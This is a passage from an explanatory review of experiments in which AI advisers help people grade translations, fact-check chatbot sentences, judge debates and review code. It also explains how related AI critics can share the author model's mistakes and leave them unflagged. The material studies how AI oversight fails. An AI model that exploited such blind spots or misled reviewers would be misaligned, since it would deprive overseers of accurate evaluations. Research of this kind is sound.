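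Different people worked with and without the AI's marks in the German study, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the marks. The unassisted figures come from eight bilingual reviewers in the earlier study by Kocmi and colleagues. Ten translators in a second unassisted group marked 1.00 errors per segment and gave a mean score of 84.5. Compared with the translators, the assisted reviewers marked only 63% more errors, but their scores were about 8 points lower, rather than the 5 points lower they were compared with the bilingual reviewers.

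### Agreement in the German study

Zouhar and colleagues had a second group of reviewers grade the translations with GPT-4's marks, and asked some reviewers to repeat their work two months later. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores put the segments in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, scores they chose | 0.376 | 0.533 |
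| Two reviewers, scores calculated from their marks | 0.327 | 0.671 |
| Same reviewer twice, scores they chose | 0.222 | 0.486 |
| Same reviewer twice, scores calculated from their marks | 0.282 | 0.689 |

When they had help, both reviewers started from the same GPT-4 marks, so the rise in the calculated scores is weak evidence of quality. Zouhar and colleagues accept this and put more weight on the scores that reviewers chose. They argue that automation bias can't explain why these scores were more stable, because only the reviewers assigned them. This argument is weak because the reviewers chose their scores with GPT-4's marks in front of them, and the method relies on marks influencing scores.

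The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two reviewers' chosen scores rose only from 0.482 to 0.520. The unassisted comparison was also between bilingual speakers and translators, who might agree less than two groups of translators would. Repeated grading avoids this problem because it compares each person with themselves, but GPT-4's marks may have steered the reviewer in the same direction both times.

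Better evidence comes from comparing the scores with those of WMT's experts. The correlation with the experts' scores was 0.240 for reviewers working alone and 0.292 for reviewers with help. These figures can't be compared with those in the table, which use a different kind of rank correlation. The help therefore seems to have made reviewers' scores somewhat more accurate as well as more alike.

However, GPT-4's scores alone had a correlation of 0.416 with the experts'. On this measure, the developer would have done better to use GPT-4's marks directly than to pay people to edit them. But the comparison favours GPT-4, because its scores and the experts' came from the same kind of formula, while reviewers chose theirs on a scale. Zouhar and colleagues also couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had seen the WMT data in training.

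The pre-marked errors made no clear difference to the ranking of the systems, which is the main purpose of WMT. Unassisted reviewers agreed with the experts on the order of 74 of the 78 pairs of systems, assisted reviewers on 73, and GPT-4 alone on 74.

One result suggests that the shared adviser was biased. Both GPT-4 and the reviewers it assisted ranked a GPT-4-based translation system first, whereas the experts ranked the human translator first. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours systems that use the same model as the adviser, and suggest using two different models to mark the errors. They also warn against using the assisted grades to test automatic measures of translation quality, which would raise the same problem as Schroeder's assisted labels.

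### Agreement between separate groups

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (*MQM Re-Annotation*, 2025) wanted to use agreement as evidence of quality without letting shared advice inflate it. Their reviewers were professional translators who regularly used the expert method. Three of them marked errors in each news document from scratch. Reviewers then edited an existing set of marks without being told whether it was their own, a colleague's, or from one of two AI advisers, based on GPT-4 and Gemini.

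Suppose Anna rechecks her own marks, while Ben rechecks Carla's. Ben may pick up some of Carla's habits, but Anna hasn't seen Ben's or Carla's marks. If Anna and Ben agree more after rechecking than before, the most likely explanation is that both sets of marks have become more accurate.

Riley and colleagues measured how often reviewers agreed on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another. Agreement between different reviewers rose after rechecking, from about 53% to 57% for Chinese–English translations and from 57% to 66% for English–German ones.

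The researchers then treated the rechecked human marks as a stand-in for the truth. They compared them with marks that other reviewers had made from scratch and with marks that those reviewers had made by editing an AI's. The first number in each cell is for reviewers starting from scratch and the second is for reviewers starting from the AI's marks:

| | Against someone who rechecked their own marks | Against someone who rechecked a colleague's |
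|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, overlap of marked text | 0.337 → 0.337 | 0.332 → 0.375 |
| English–German, overlap of marked text | 0.384 → 0.401 | 0.368 → 0.428 |
| Chinese–English, which translation is better | 0.528 → 0.530 | 0.530 → 0.552 |
| English–German, which translation is better | 0.598 → 0.632 | 0.579 → 0.630 |

Starting from the AI's marks helped in seven of the eight comparisons, though some of the gains were tiny, and made no difference in the eighth. The stand-in marks weren't based on an AI's marks, so these gains are better evidence of accuracy than the higher agreement among reviewers who all saw GPT-4's marks.

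The gains may not all be due to the AI, though. The people who edited its marks had already graded the same translations from scratch, so this was their second look. Riley and colleagues found that a second look helped even when people rechecked their own marks, mainly because they noticed errors they had missed. A fairer test would give the AI's marks to reviewers who had never seen the translations.

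The separate groups might also have missed the same errors, since all the reviewers were professionals trained in the same method. The Gemini-based adviser had learned from human marks collected by WMT in earlier years, so it could have pulled reviewers toward the habits of similar reviewers.

### Errors the adviser missed

Zouhar and colleagues tested their reviewers by replacing a few words of some translations with random ones, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". They made sure that GPT-4's error marks didn't cover the replaced words. Each reviewer also graded the unaltered versions.

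| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the seeded error | 56% | 71% |
| Scored the damaged version lower | 86% | 76% |
| Mean score of the undamaged version | 79.5 | 75.8 |
| Mean score of the damaged version | 52.6 | 52.6 |

The first row shows the opposite of Skitka's flight simulator result, where people with an aid missed far more of the events it failed to flag than people without one. Perhaps editing existing marks made the translators more willing to add their own. But different people worked with and without help here too, and an unassisted reviewer could take points off for the nonsense without marking it. Random words are also easier to notice than a fluent mistranslation.

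The second row is less favourable to the AI's help. Assisted reviewers failed to give the damaged version a lower score in about a quarter of cases, compared with a seventh for unassisted reviewers. Both groups gave damaged translations an average of 52.6, but assisted reviewers gave the undamaged versions lower scores, so their average gap between the two versions was smaller. Perhaps GPT-4's marks drew attention to lesser faults that appeared in both versions.

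After the adviser missed an obvious seeded error, reviewers accepted 73% of its marks in the next document, down from 84% in the document just before the error. Zouhar and colleagues see this as a slight loss of trust that didn't stop people from using the advice. It also means that one obvious miss led people to reject more marks elsewhere, whether or not those marks were wrong.

Ordinary omissions are more worrying than the seeded ones. GPT-4 marked 1.51 errors per segment, and the reviewers it assisted ended up with 1.63, less than half the number that experts found. In the 24% of segments where GPT-4 marked nothing, reviewers added nothing 88% of the time. Zouhar and colleagues conclude from this that GPT-4 rarely misses errors, and suggest saving almost a quarter of the budget by not showing such segments to reviewers. But reviewers may not look very hard for errors in a translation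 without any marks, so the fact that they added none is weak evidence that there aren't any.

Google's reviewers behaved quite differently, deleting about 25 of every 100 errors the AI advisers had marked in the English–German translations and adding about 202. GPT-4 was one of those advisers, so it can evidently miss many errors that people can find. The Google reviewers' training in the expert method probably helped, and their earlier work on the same translations may have helped too.

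### False marks

An adviser can also mark text that is fine. Riley and colleagues tested this by adding false "major" error marks to the translations of one document in each language pair. They put the false marks on words that none of the three original reviewers had marked, and mixed them with real human marks.

Reviewers kept 12.8% of the false errors unchanged for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German. Riley and colleagues had expected them to keep almost none. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few reviewers kept many more than the others, including one English–German reviewer who kept 78.8%.

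If an adviser placed one false major error in each of ten translations, such a reviewer would fail to remove about eight of them and would wrongly deduct about 40 points in total. A reviewer at the median rate for English–German would wrongly deduct about 7 points. If the first reviewer graded more of one system's translations than another's, the ranking of the systems could also be wrong.

Most reviewers judged the marks on their merits. They kept 81% to 83% of their own earlier marks, 62% to 67% of a colleague's and about 48% of an AI's. They didn't know which were which, so they couldn't have deferred to the AI because of its reputation, although some may have deferred to whatever was already on the screen.

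### Whether automation bias was low

Zouhar and colleagues conclude that automation bias was low in their study. Their evidence is the seeded errors and the fact that reviewers edited GPT-4's marks as much at the end of the task as at the beginning. The steady editing suggests that reviewers didn't become complacent over time, but they could have relied on the marks too much from the start.

The lower scores don't show that they did. The experts found even more errors than the assisted reviewers, and the assisted scores were closer to the experts' than the unassisted scores were. Many of the extra marks were therefore probably right, and the unassisted reviewers had probably been too generous.

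The evidence for low automation bias is strongest for false marks, which most of Google's professionals removed. It is weaker for missing marks, because the German reviewers marked few additional errors and the seeded errors were obvious. Bias can also be low on average but high in some reviewers, one of whom kept 78.8% of the false marks. A developer who uses pre-marked errors should therefore test each reviewer with both false and missing marks, including unmarked mistranslations that read fluently.

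### Newer advisers and other ways to agree

Pre-marked errors are now easy to use. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes an evaluation tool with them as a built-in option, and WMT uses the tool for its 2026 human evaluation.

The time savings have been modest. The German reviewers took 52 seconds per segment with help and 58 without. At Google, editing an AI's marks instead of starting from scratch saved 12% of the time for Chinese–English and 2% for English–German. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied a related task, in which professionals corrected translations with and without highlighted errors. With the highlights, two-thirds took up to twice as long on biomedical texts, but two-thirds were up to three times as fast on social media posts.

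Models have become considerably better at marking errors since these experiments. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) compared error marks from several sources with those of expert linguists on English–Russian translations. On a scale where 100 means identical marks, another expert scored 45.5, WMT's reviewers 20.6, and a combination of three recent models 52.1. Reviewers should gain more from advice this good, but they will also find it harder to improve on.

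*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) tested four models and found that they had particular trouble with minor errors. The overlap between two people's marks for minor errors scored 0.33 out of 1, while no model's overlap with a person scored above 0.17. As translation systems make fewer major errors, minor ones matter more for telling the best systems apart.

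A developer who mainly wants reviewers to agree may not need model advice. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators graded English–Japanese translations either one at a time or several at once. Showing three translations of the same text side by side reduced the average gap between two reviewers' scores from 20 points to 17 and the time per segment from 78 seconds to 54. No model had marked the errors for these reviewers, but they could compare each translation with others, as with the paired apartments.

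## Checking facts in chatbot answers with an AI fact-checker

A reviewer checking a chatbot's claim about a painkiller usually has to look it up, whereas a translator can judge a translation from the two texts alone. An AI fact-checker can do the search for the reviewer, but the developer then has to choose whether to show her the evidence it found, its conclusion, or both.

### Explanations and retrieved passages

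*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these options in an experiment where 80 crowd workers judged whether claims were true or false. Other crowd workers had written the claims, based on Wikipedia, to be as misleading as possible. One group saw only the claim, and a second also saw ten relevant passages from Wikipedia. A third saw the claim and a paragraph in which ChatGPT used those passages to explain why the claim was true or false. A fourth saw both the passages and the explanation, and a fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

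ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right, depending on whether that verdict was right:

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two opposed explanations | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages, compared with 59% with the claim alone. Reading the explanation took about a minute per claim, and reading the passages took two and a half minutes. A developer who looked only at these averages would choose the explanations.

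People who had both the explanation and the passages took slightly longer than those who had only the passages, so they evidently read the evidence. They still did worse than the passages-only group when the explanation was wrong (43% against 54%). With only 16 people in each group, this difference could be chance, but we would expect it if people defer to an explanation or anchor on it, and not if they are only saving effort. People who rejected a wrong explanation without seeing the passages most often did so because they noticed that it contradicted itself. More capable models probably make that mistake less often.

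### How the DeepMind adviser works

Jain and colleagues studied the same choice with real chatbot output. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. One sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, was that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

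The adviser was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It searched the web for evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted results. The adviser's final verdict was the most common one among the usable runs, and its confidence score was the share of those runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs gave "accurate", the final verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

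The reviewers were crowd workers with no particular skill in checking facts. In the first experiment, 475 reviewers working without help were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence, with an average of between five and six reviewers per sentence, raised this to 80.6%. The adviser alone was right 87.7% of the time, so a developer who had to choose between them would have chosen the adviser.

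### Sending people the uncertain sentences

As the adviser's confidence fell, its accuracy fell faster than the reviewers' did. Jain and colleagues therefore accepted the adviser's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and asked people otherwise.

This approach sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to human reviewers. The adviser was right on 60.5% of them, and the majority verdict of unaided reviewers was right on 71.3%. Replacing the adviser's verdicts with the reviewers' on those sentences produced a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts and raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

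The researchers chose 62% because it was among the thresholds that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. But a range of thresholds below 74% beat the adviser, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

More seriously, the rule can't catch mistakes the adviser makes confidently. Judging from the figures, the adviser was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences that people never saw. That is a good rate, but the adviser still got about 125 of them wrong, more than half of all its mistakes.

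### Ten ways of showing advice

The researchers then tested whether the adviser could help people with the uncertain sentences, even though it was worse at judging them than the people were. They divided reviewers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked alone, one saw the adviser's search results, and one saw the search results and the selected quotations, which is evidence-only advice. Six groups saw different combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The last group saw two full fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts.

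Individual reviewers without help were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences. Evidence-only advice raised this to 73.3%, and no other form of advice produced a statistically significant improvement. Reviewers who saw search results without the quotations were right on 68.7%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the selection of relevant passages.

The results look quite different when split by whether the adviser's verdict was right:

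| Advice | All 280 sentences | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Evidence only | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure is implied by the others in its row.)

Showing reviewers both the adviser's reasoning and its verdict helped most when the adviser was right and hurt most when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence helped less when the adviser was right, but did no harm when it was wrong. Reviewers still relied too much on verdicts when they were paid a bonus for accuracy.

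The finding that people over-relied on verdicts with reasoning is statistically strong. The advantage of evidence-only advice is less certain. It was the one clear success among nine kinds of advice, with a p-value of 0.023. In nine tests, one result can easily reach that level by chance. Evidence-only advice also wasn't significantly better than evidence with reasoning and verdicts.

Showing confidence scores did little to stop reviewers from over-relying on the adviser's verdicts, even though every score was low. The adviser's confidence was 62% or less on all 280 sentences, and the display described even 65% as "low".

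Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, suggest one reason. In their interviews, people disagreed about what a chatbot's "confidence" meant, and one interviewee took high confidence as a sign that the system had already checked the answer. In their experiment with 5,151 people, a high-confidence label raised an answer's perceived accuracy to 3.77 out of 5, from 3.62 with a low-confidence label. Whether the answer was correct made about as much difference.

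### When a verdict is better than evidence

Evidence-only advice did best on sentences where the adviser was often wrong. It wouldn't necessarily do best with a more reliable adviser.

Compared with evidence alone, adding reasoning and verdicts raised reviewers' accuracy by about 7 percentage points when the adviser was right and lowered it by about 19 when the adviser was wrong. If reviewers always responded this way, adding them would raise overall accuracy once the adviser was right more than about 74% of the time. The same calculation for Si's experiment gives about 70%. ChatGPT was right on 78% of Si's claims, not far above that level, which may explain why explanations and passages did about equally well there. The DeepMind adviser was right on only 60.5% of the uncertain sentences, so evidence alone did better.

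Jain and colleagues did find that more leading advice could beat evidence on sentences where the adviser was more confident. But if the adviser is reliable enough, the developer no longer needs the reviewer:

| | Verdicts beat evidence if the adviser is right more than | The adviser alone beats people shown its verdict if it is right more than |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 74% | 76% |
| Si and colleagues | 70% | 73% |

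In both experiments, showing a single reviewer the verdict would be the most accurate option only if the verdicts' reliability fell within a narrow range. If they are less reliable than that, the developer should show her the evidence instead, and if they are more reliable, the developer should use the verdict without asking her. The percentages are rough because they assume that people respond to advice in the same way however reliable it is. The range would be wider for reviewers who are better at spotting wrong verdicts.

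### Pooled votes and agreement

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only condition with 264 people and took majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual reviewers. When the routing rule used these votes instead of the unaided ones, its accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%, the best result in the study.

The researchers opened this experiment to all previous participants, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In a later wave, the evidence did not significantly help practised reviewers.

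The jump from 75.1% to 84.5% also suggests that the reviewers' mistakes were partly independent. Three independent reviewers who were each right 75.1% of the time would reach about 84.5% by majority vote, and five would reach about 90%. The study used roughly five votes per sentence, so the evidence-assisted reviewers' combined votes were about as accurate as those of three independent reviewers. Some of their shared mistakes probably came from sentences that were hard for everyone.

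Combining several reviewers' judgments should help less when the advice they see includes a verdict. In Si's experiment, people who saw a wrong explanation were right only 35% of the time. If five such people voted and their mistakes were otherwise independent, the majority would be right only about 24% of the time, because each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Across all the claims, five-person majorities would be right about 82% of the time with explanations and 86% with passages, although individuals were almost equally accurate with either.

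Jain and colleagues report accuracy but not agreement, so their study can't show directly whether advice made reviewers more alike. The accuracy figures do allow a rough estimate. The table assumes that two reviewers make independent mistakes, apart from the effect of whether the adviser was right:

| Advice | Accuracy of one reviewer | Estimated agreement between two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 57% |
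| Evidence only | 73.3% | 62% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 66% |

True agreement was probably higher than estimated in all three groups, since some sentences are easier than others. But if the estimated order is right, a developer who chose the form of advice that produced the most agreement among reviewers would have picked the verdicts and ended up with less accurate labels.

### Newer tests of explanations

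The DeepMind adviser used a model from 2024, and Si's used an older one. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a newer but fairly small model, GPT-OSS 20B. The model extracted facts from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced about 30% of its answers with plausible wrong ones, and 162 people judged which were correct. They had the full article, three retrieved passages, or an explanation from what they believed was a second AI checking the answer.

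| | Full article | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (implied) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, and people felt equally confident in all three groups. But people with explanations accepted far more answers than they should have and missed most of the wrong ones. They also trusted the AI that had extracted the answers more. The effect was strongest for lists and summaries, which are harder to check than a place name.

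This was a harsh test of explanations, because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer it was given. When an answer was wrong, the model sometimes refused and explained the error, but it often defended the answer. A model told to judge whether each answer was correct would have misled people less often.

Explanations may also mislead people less when the evidence is easy to open. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), *Show me the evidence*, 208 people saw an AI's verdict on eight claims and could open two pieces of evidence with a click. They chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time with no explanation, 39.5% when the AI explained its verdict, and 32.1% when it explained its uncertainty. These differences were not statistically significant.

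Most people looked at the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that gave people links to outside websites, only 10% to 28% clicked on them. Explanations reduced this checking. People with no explanation opened all the evidence 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for those who had one. Every participant saw a verdict, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better with evidence alone.

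### Two advisers on opposite sides

Another way to keep people from simply following a verdict is to show them the case for each side. AI safety researchers have proposed this as a way for people to supervise systems that have more knowledge than they do. Two AI systems debate a question, and a person decides which is right. The researchers hope that the honest side can expose a falsehood more easily than the dishonest side can defend it.

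In the DeepMind study, opposed arguments caused no over-reliance but also gave no benefit. Reviewers were right on 64.9% of the uncertain sentences, slightly but not significantly fewer than without help. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of advice. The researchers also hadn't trained the adviser to argue against its own verdict. In Si's experiment, opposed explanations helped people when ChatGPT's single verdict was wrong, but lowered their accuracy by 14 points when it was right.

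Interactive debates have worked better. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing arguments from GPT-4o. In some sessions, two copies of the model argued for opposite sides over three rounds, citing sources and answering the person's questions. In others, a single copy argued for one side. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but it stayed about the same with the single adviser (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

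However, the researchers made the single adviser argue for the wrong side about half of the time, so its advice was bound to be unreliable. People abandoned a correct answer about half of the time when the adviser argued against it. The published figures imply that people were right about 84% of the time after hearing a single adviser argue for the truth, and 37% after hearing one argue for a falsehood. At those rates, people would do better with a single adviser than with debate if the adviser were right more than about 70% of the time. Again, an adviser that good would be at least as accurate as the people it advised.

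Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows which side to trust. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a situation like this with a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5. They chose ten science and technology topics that most people know little about, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate about them, and chose again.

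Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser, who also argued for an assigned side. When the researchers used weighted voting to combine several people's judgments of the same debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The gains from debate are real improvements for people who started out misinformed, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements. A developer who needed accurate labels would want something better than a single judge of such a debate.

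These results may differ from DeepMind's because of the format as well as the models. Rahman's participants spent about 11 minutes on each claim and could question the debaters. Carro's participants read a single debate, with each turn limited to about 100 words. DeepMind's reviewers had to read two long fact-checks for each of dozens of sentences.

### Experts who check an AI's verdicts

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result in favour of showing verdicts. The researchers asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports in their own fields. Among these claims, they hid 143 with known answers, most of which they had made false by altering a sentence. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly.

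An AI agent then checked the same claims. Where it disagreed with a specialist, it gave its verdict and reasons, and the specialist decided whether the agent's case was stronger than the existing one. Huang and colleagues did this three times with increasingly capable agents, the last of which used GPT-5. By the end, the labels were right on 90.9% of the hidden claims.

A breakdown that appears to cover the first of these rounds, since its totals match, shows how the specialists used the agent's advice. The agent was right on about 73% of the hidden claims. Specialists switched 80% of the time when they had been wrong and the agent was right, and kept their answer 83% of the time when they had been right and the agent was wrong. Both rates are higher than in the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, especially the rate of switching. The specialists' labels reached about 80%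 accuracy, higher than the specialists or the agent had achieved alone.

Several things may have made these verdicts more useful than DeepMind's. The specialists knew the subject, had already reached their own conclusions, and had to compare two sets of reasons. They knew their pay depended partly on passing hidden tests. They also got a second look at the claims, and no control group took a second look without the agent's help. In the translation studies, a second look alone made reviewers more accurate. Since four out of five hidden claims were false, specialists who simply became more suspicious would also have scored better on them.

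Like DeepMind's routing rule, this method saves work by sending people only some of the items. The specialists had 621 claims to check at the start and 182 in the last round. The method misses mistakes that the agent and the specialist share, whereas DeepMind's rule misses those the adviser makes confidently. In the first round, the agent and the specialist were both wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims. Because they agreed, nobody looked at those claims again until a later agent disagreed.

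## AI critiques of code and text, and critics that share the author's mistakes

The agent that helped Huang's specialists gave a verdict and its reasons. An adviser can also name a flaw without giving a verdict. If it writes that the painkiller answer fails to warn people with high blood pressure, the reviewer still has to decide whether that is true and how many points to take off.

### Flaws in summaries

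In an early test of such critiques at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) asked people to find flaws in summaries of one aspect of a text. One summary said that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game. People either worked alone or saw up to eight critiques from a language model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

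People with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were more serious. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help, and gave them an average score of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

The critiques seem to have helped people find real flaws without making them much more likely to accept false complaints, which could also have explained the lower scores. To check this, the researchers had writers plant a hard-to-spot flaw in some summaries. People with critiques found 45% of these flaws, and people without them found 27%. The writers judged about the same share of reported flaws to be valid in both groups (71% with critiques and 73% without). Even with critiques, people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

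The researchers had first tried a task closer to the one used in training, in which people choose the better of two answers. Human-written critiques made people more accurate, but any gain from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Bugs in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. The human reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. Some of the code contained subtle bugs that the researchers had paid people to insert, and the rest contained ChatGPT's own bugs, which reviewers had already found.

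CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than reviewers working alone, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also invented bugs and made trivial complaints more often than the reviewers did. Longer critiques included more real bugs and more invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance, but they didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

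Some reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in, a form of pre-annotation. On ChatGPT's own bugs, their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and more thorough than those of people working alone. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than those of people working alone. These reviewers often deleted comments and less often added any, so they improved on the model mainly by removing its mistakes.

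CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique gave a substantially lower rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second reviewers did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison favors the critiques because CriticGPT had picked out the answers in the first group, and some of them might have received lower ratings anyway.

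Critiques did not significantly help reviewers on harder problems. Reviewers had 20 minutes to choose which of two solutions to a competition programming problem worked, without running the code. To find pairs this difficult, the researchers had generated many solutions, but only one critique of each. They suspect that critics would need more computing power to spot such bugs.

### Whether critiques bring scores together

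Neither OpenAI study measured whether critiques made reviewers' grades more alike. Saunders and colleagues assigned only one person to each version of the task for each summary, so no two people graded the same summary with the same help. McAleese and colleagues measured agreement about the critiques, not the code. Reviewers agreed most on whether a critique mentioned a particular known bug. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed more when they had a description of an inserted bug. Pointing to a concrete flaw evidently helps people agree. But these descriptions came from the people who had inserted the bugs, so the bugs were real. A plausible description of an imaginary bug might also produce agreement.

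Unlike a suggested score, a critique doesn't necessarily bring reviewers' scores closer together. Suppose the five reviewers of the painkiller answer, who gave it 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, all read a critique saying that it contains a dangerous mistake. If each takes off two points, the bias disappears but the noise is still 2. If instead the two harshest reviewers had already noticed the mistake, they keep their scores. The other three each take off three points, so the scores become 3, 5, 3, 4 and 6, and the noise falls to about 1.2. A critique therefore increases agreement most when reviewers disagree because only some of them have noticed a flaw, and less when they disagree about how much the flaw matters.

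*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar separation for academic papers. The person who writes a critique could not turn it into a recommendation to accept or reject the paper without independent scrutiny.

### Later tests with human reviewers

More recent evidence is less encouraging. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of a language model's review. They found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, saved no time, and felt no more confident. The model's comments had redirected their attention, which is harmful if a reviewer confirms small faults instead of looking for a large one.

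Developers may still like AI-written reviews. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar that compared two tools. One showed developers an AI-written review at the start, and the other let them ask questions as they worked. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show that they caught more bugs with that tool.

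In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model helps people check its own answers. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and then discussed them with a chatbot. The chatbot answered three of each person's four questions correctly. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the chatbot. Half of the participants also read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the chatbot's own answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

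In the second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online, and one group also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. The guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong.

### Why shared mistakes are hard to notice

In the apartment experiment, the adviser's mistakes were unrelated to what people were judging. But a developer may grade a chatbot using a critic built from the same model. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them, and CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same version of GPT-4. If the chatbot wrongly treats a painkiller as safe to take with blood-pressure tablets, a closely related critic may make the same mistake.

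Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A critic flags every answer that differs from the one it would have given, and it would also have got 100 wrong. If the two models' mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong on about 10 questions. If they are close relatives, they might both be wrong on 50. The table assumes that when both are wrong, they make the same mistake:

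| | Unrelated critic | Related critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Right answers flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong answers passed | 10 | 50 |
| Share of passed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

The critics are equally accurate, but the related one misses five times as many mistakes. A reviewer who checks every flag will find half of them justified with either critic, so she can't tell from experience which kind she has. She may prefer the related critic because it raises fewer false alarms.

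The related critic's failures are all wrong answers that it passes, and the reviewer is least likely to check the answers it passes. She may feel that two systems have confirmed an answer when both have made the same mistake.

Tests with seeded errors can fail to show that a critic shares the author model's mistakes. A person may plant a bug that the author model would never have written, and a related critic could catch it easily but still miss the author model's own bugs. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs were quite different from the errors that language models naturally make.

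A related critic can still help, because recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster. But the models could often detect that a summary was flawed without being able to name the flaw. In those cases, a reviewer who sees only the written critique misses some of what the critic detected.

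### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced a match 33% of the time. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

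Models from the same company were more likely to share mistakes. More accurate models were also more likely to share mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for judging the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were mistaken. A critic may therefore be unreliable for evaluating a new model that is better than itself.

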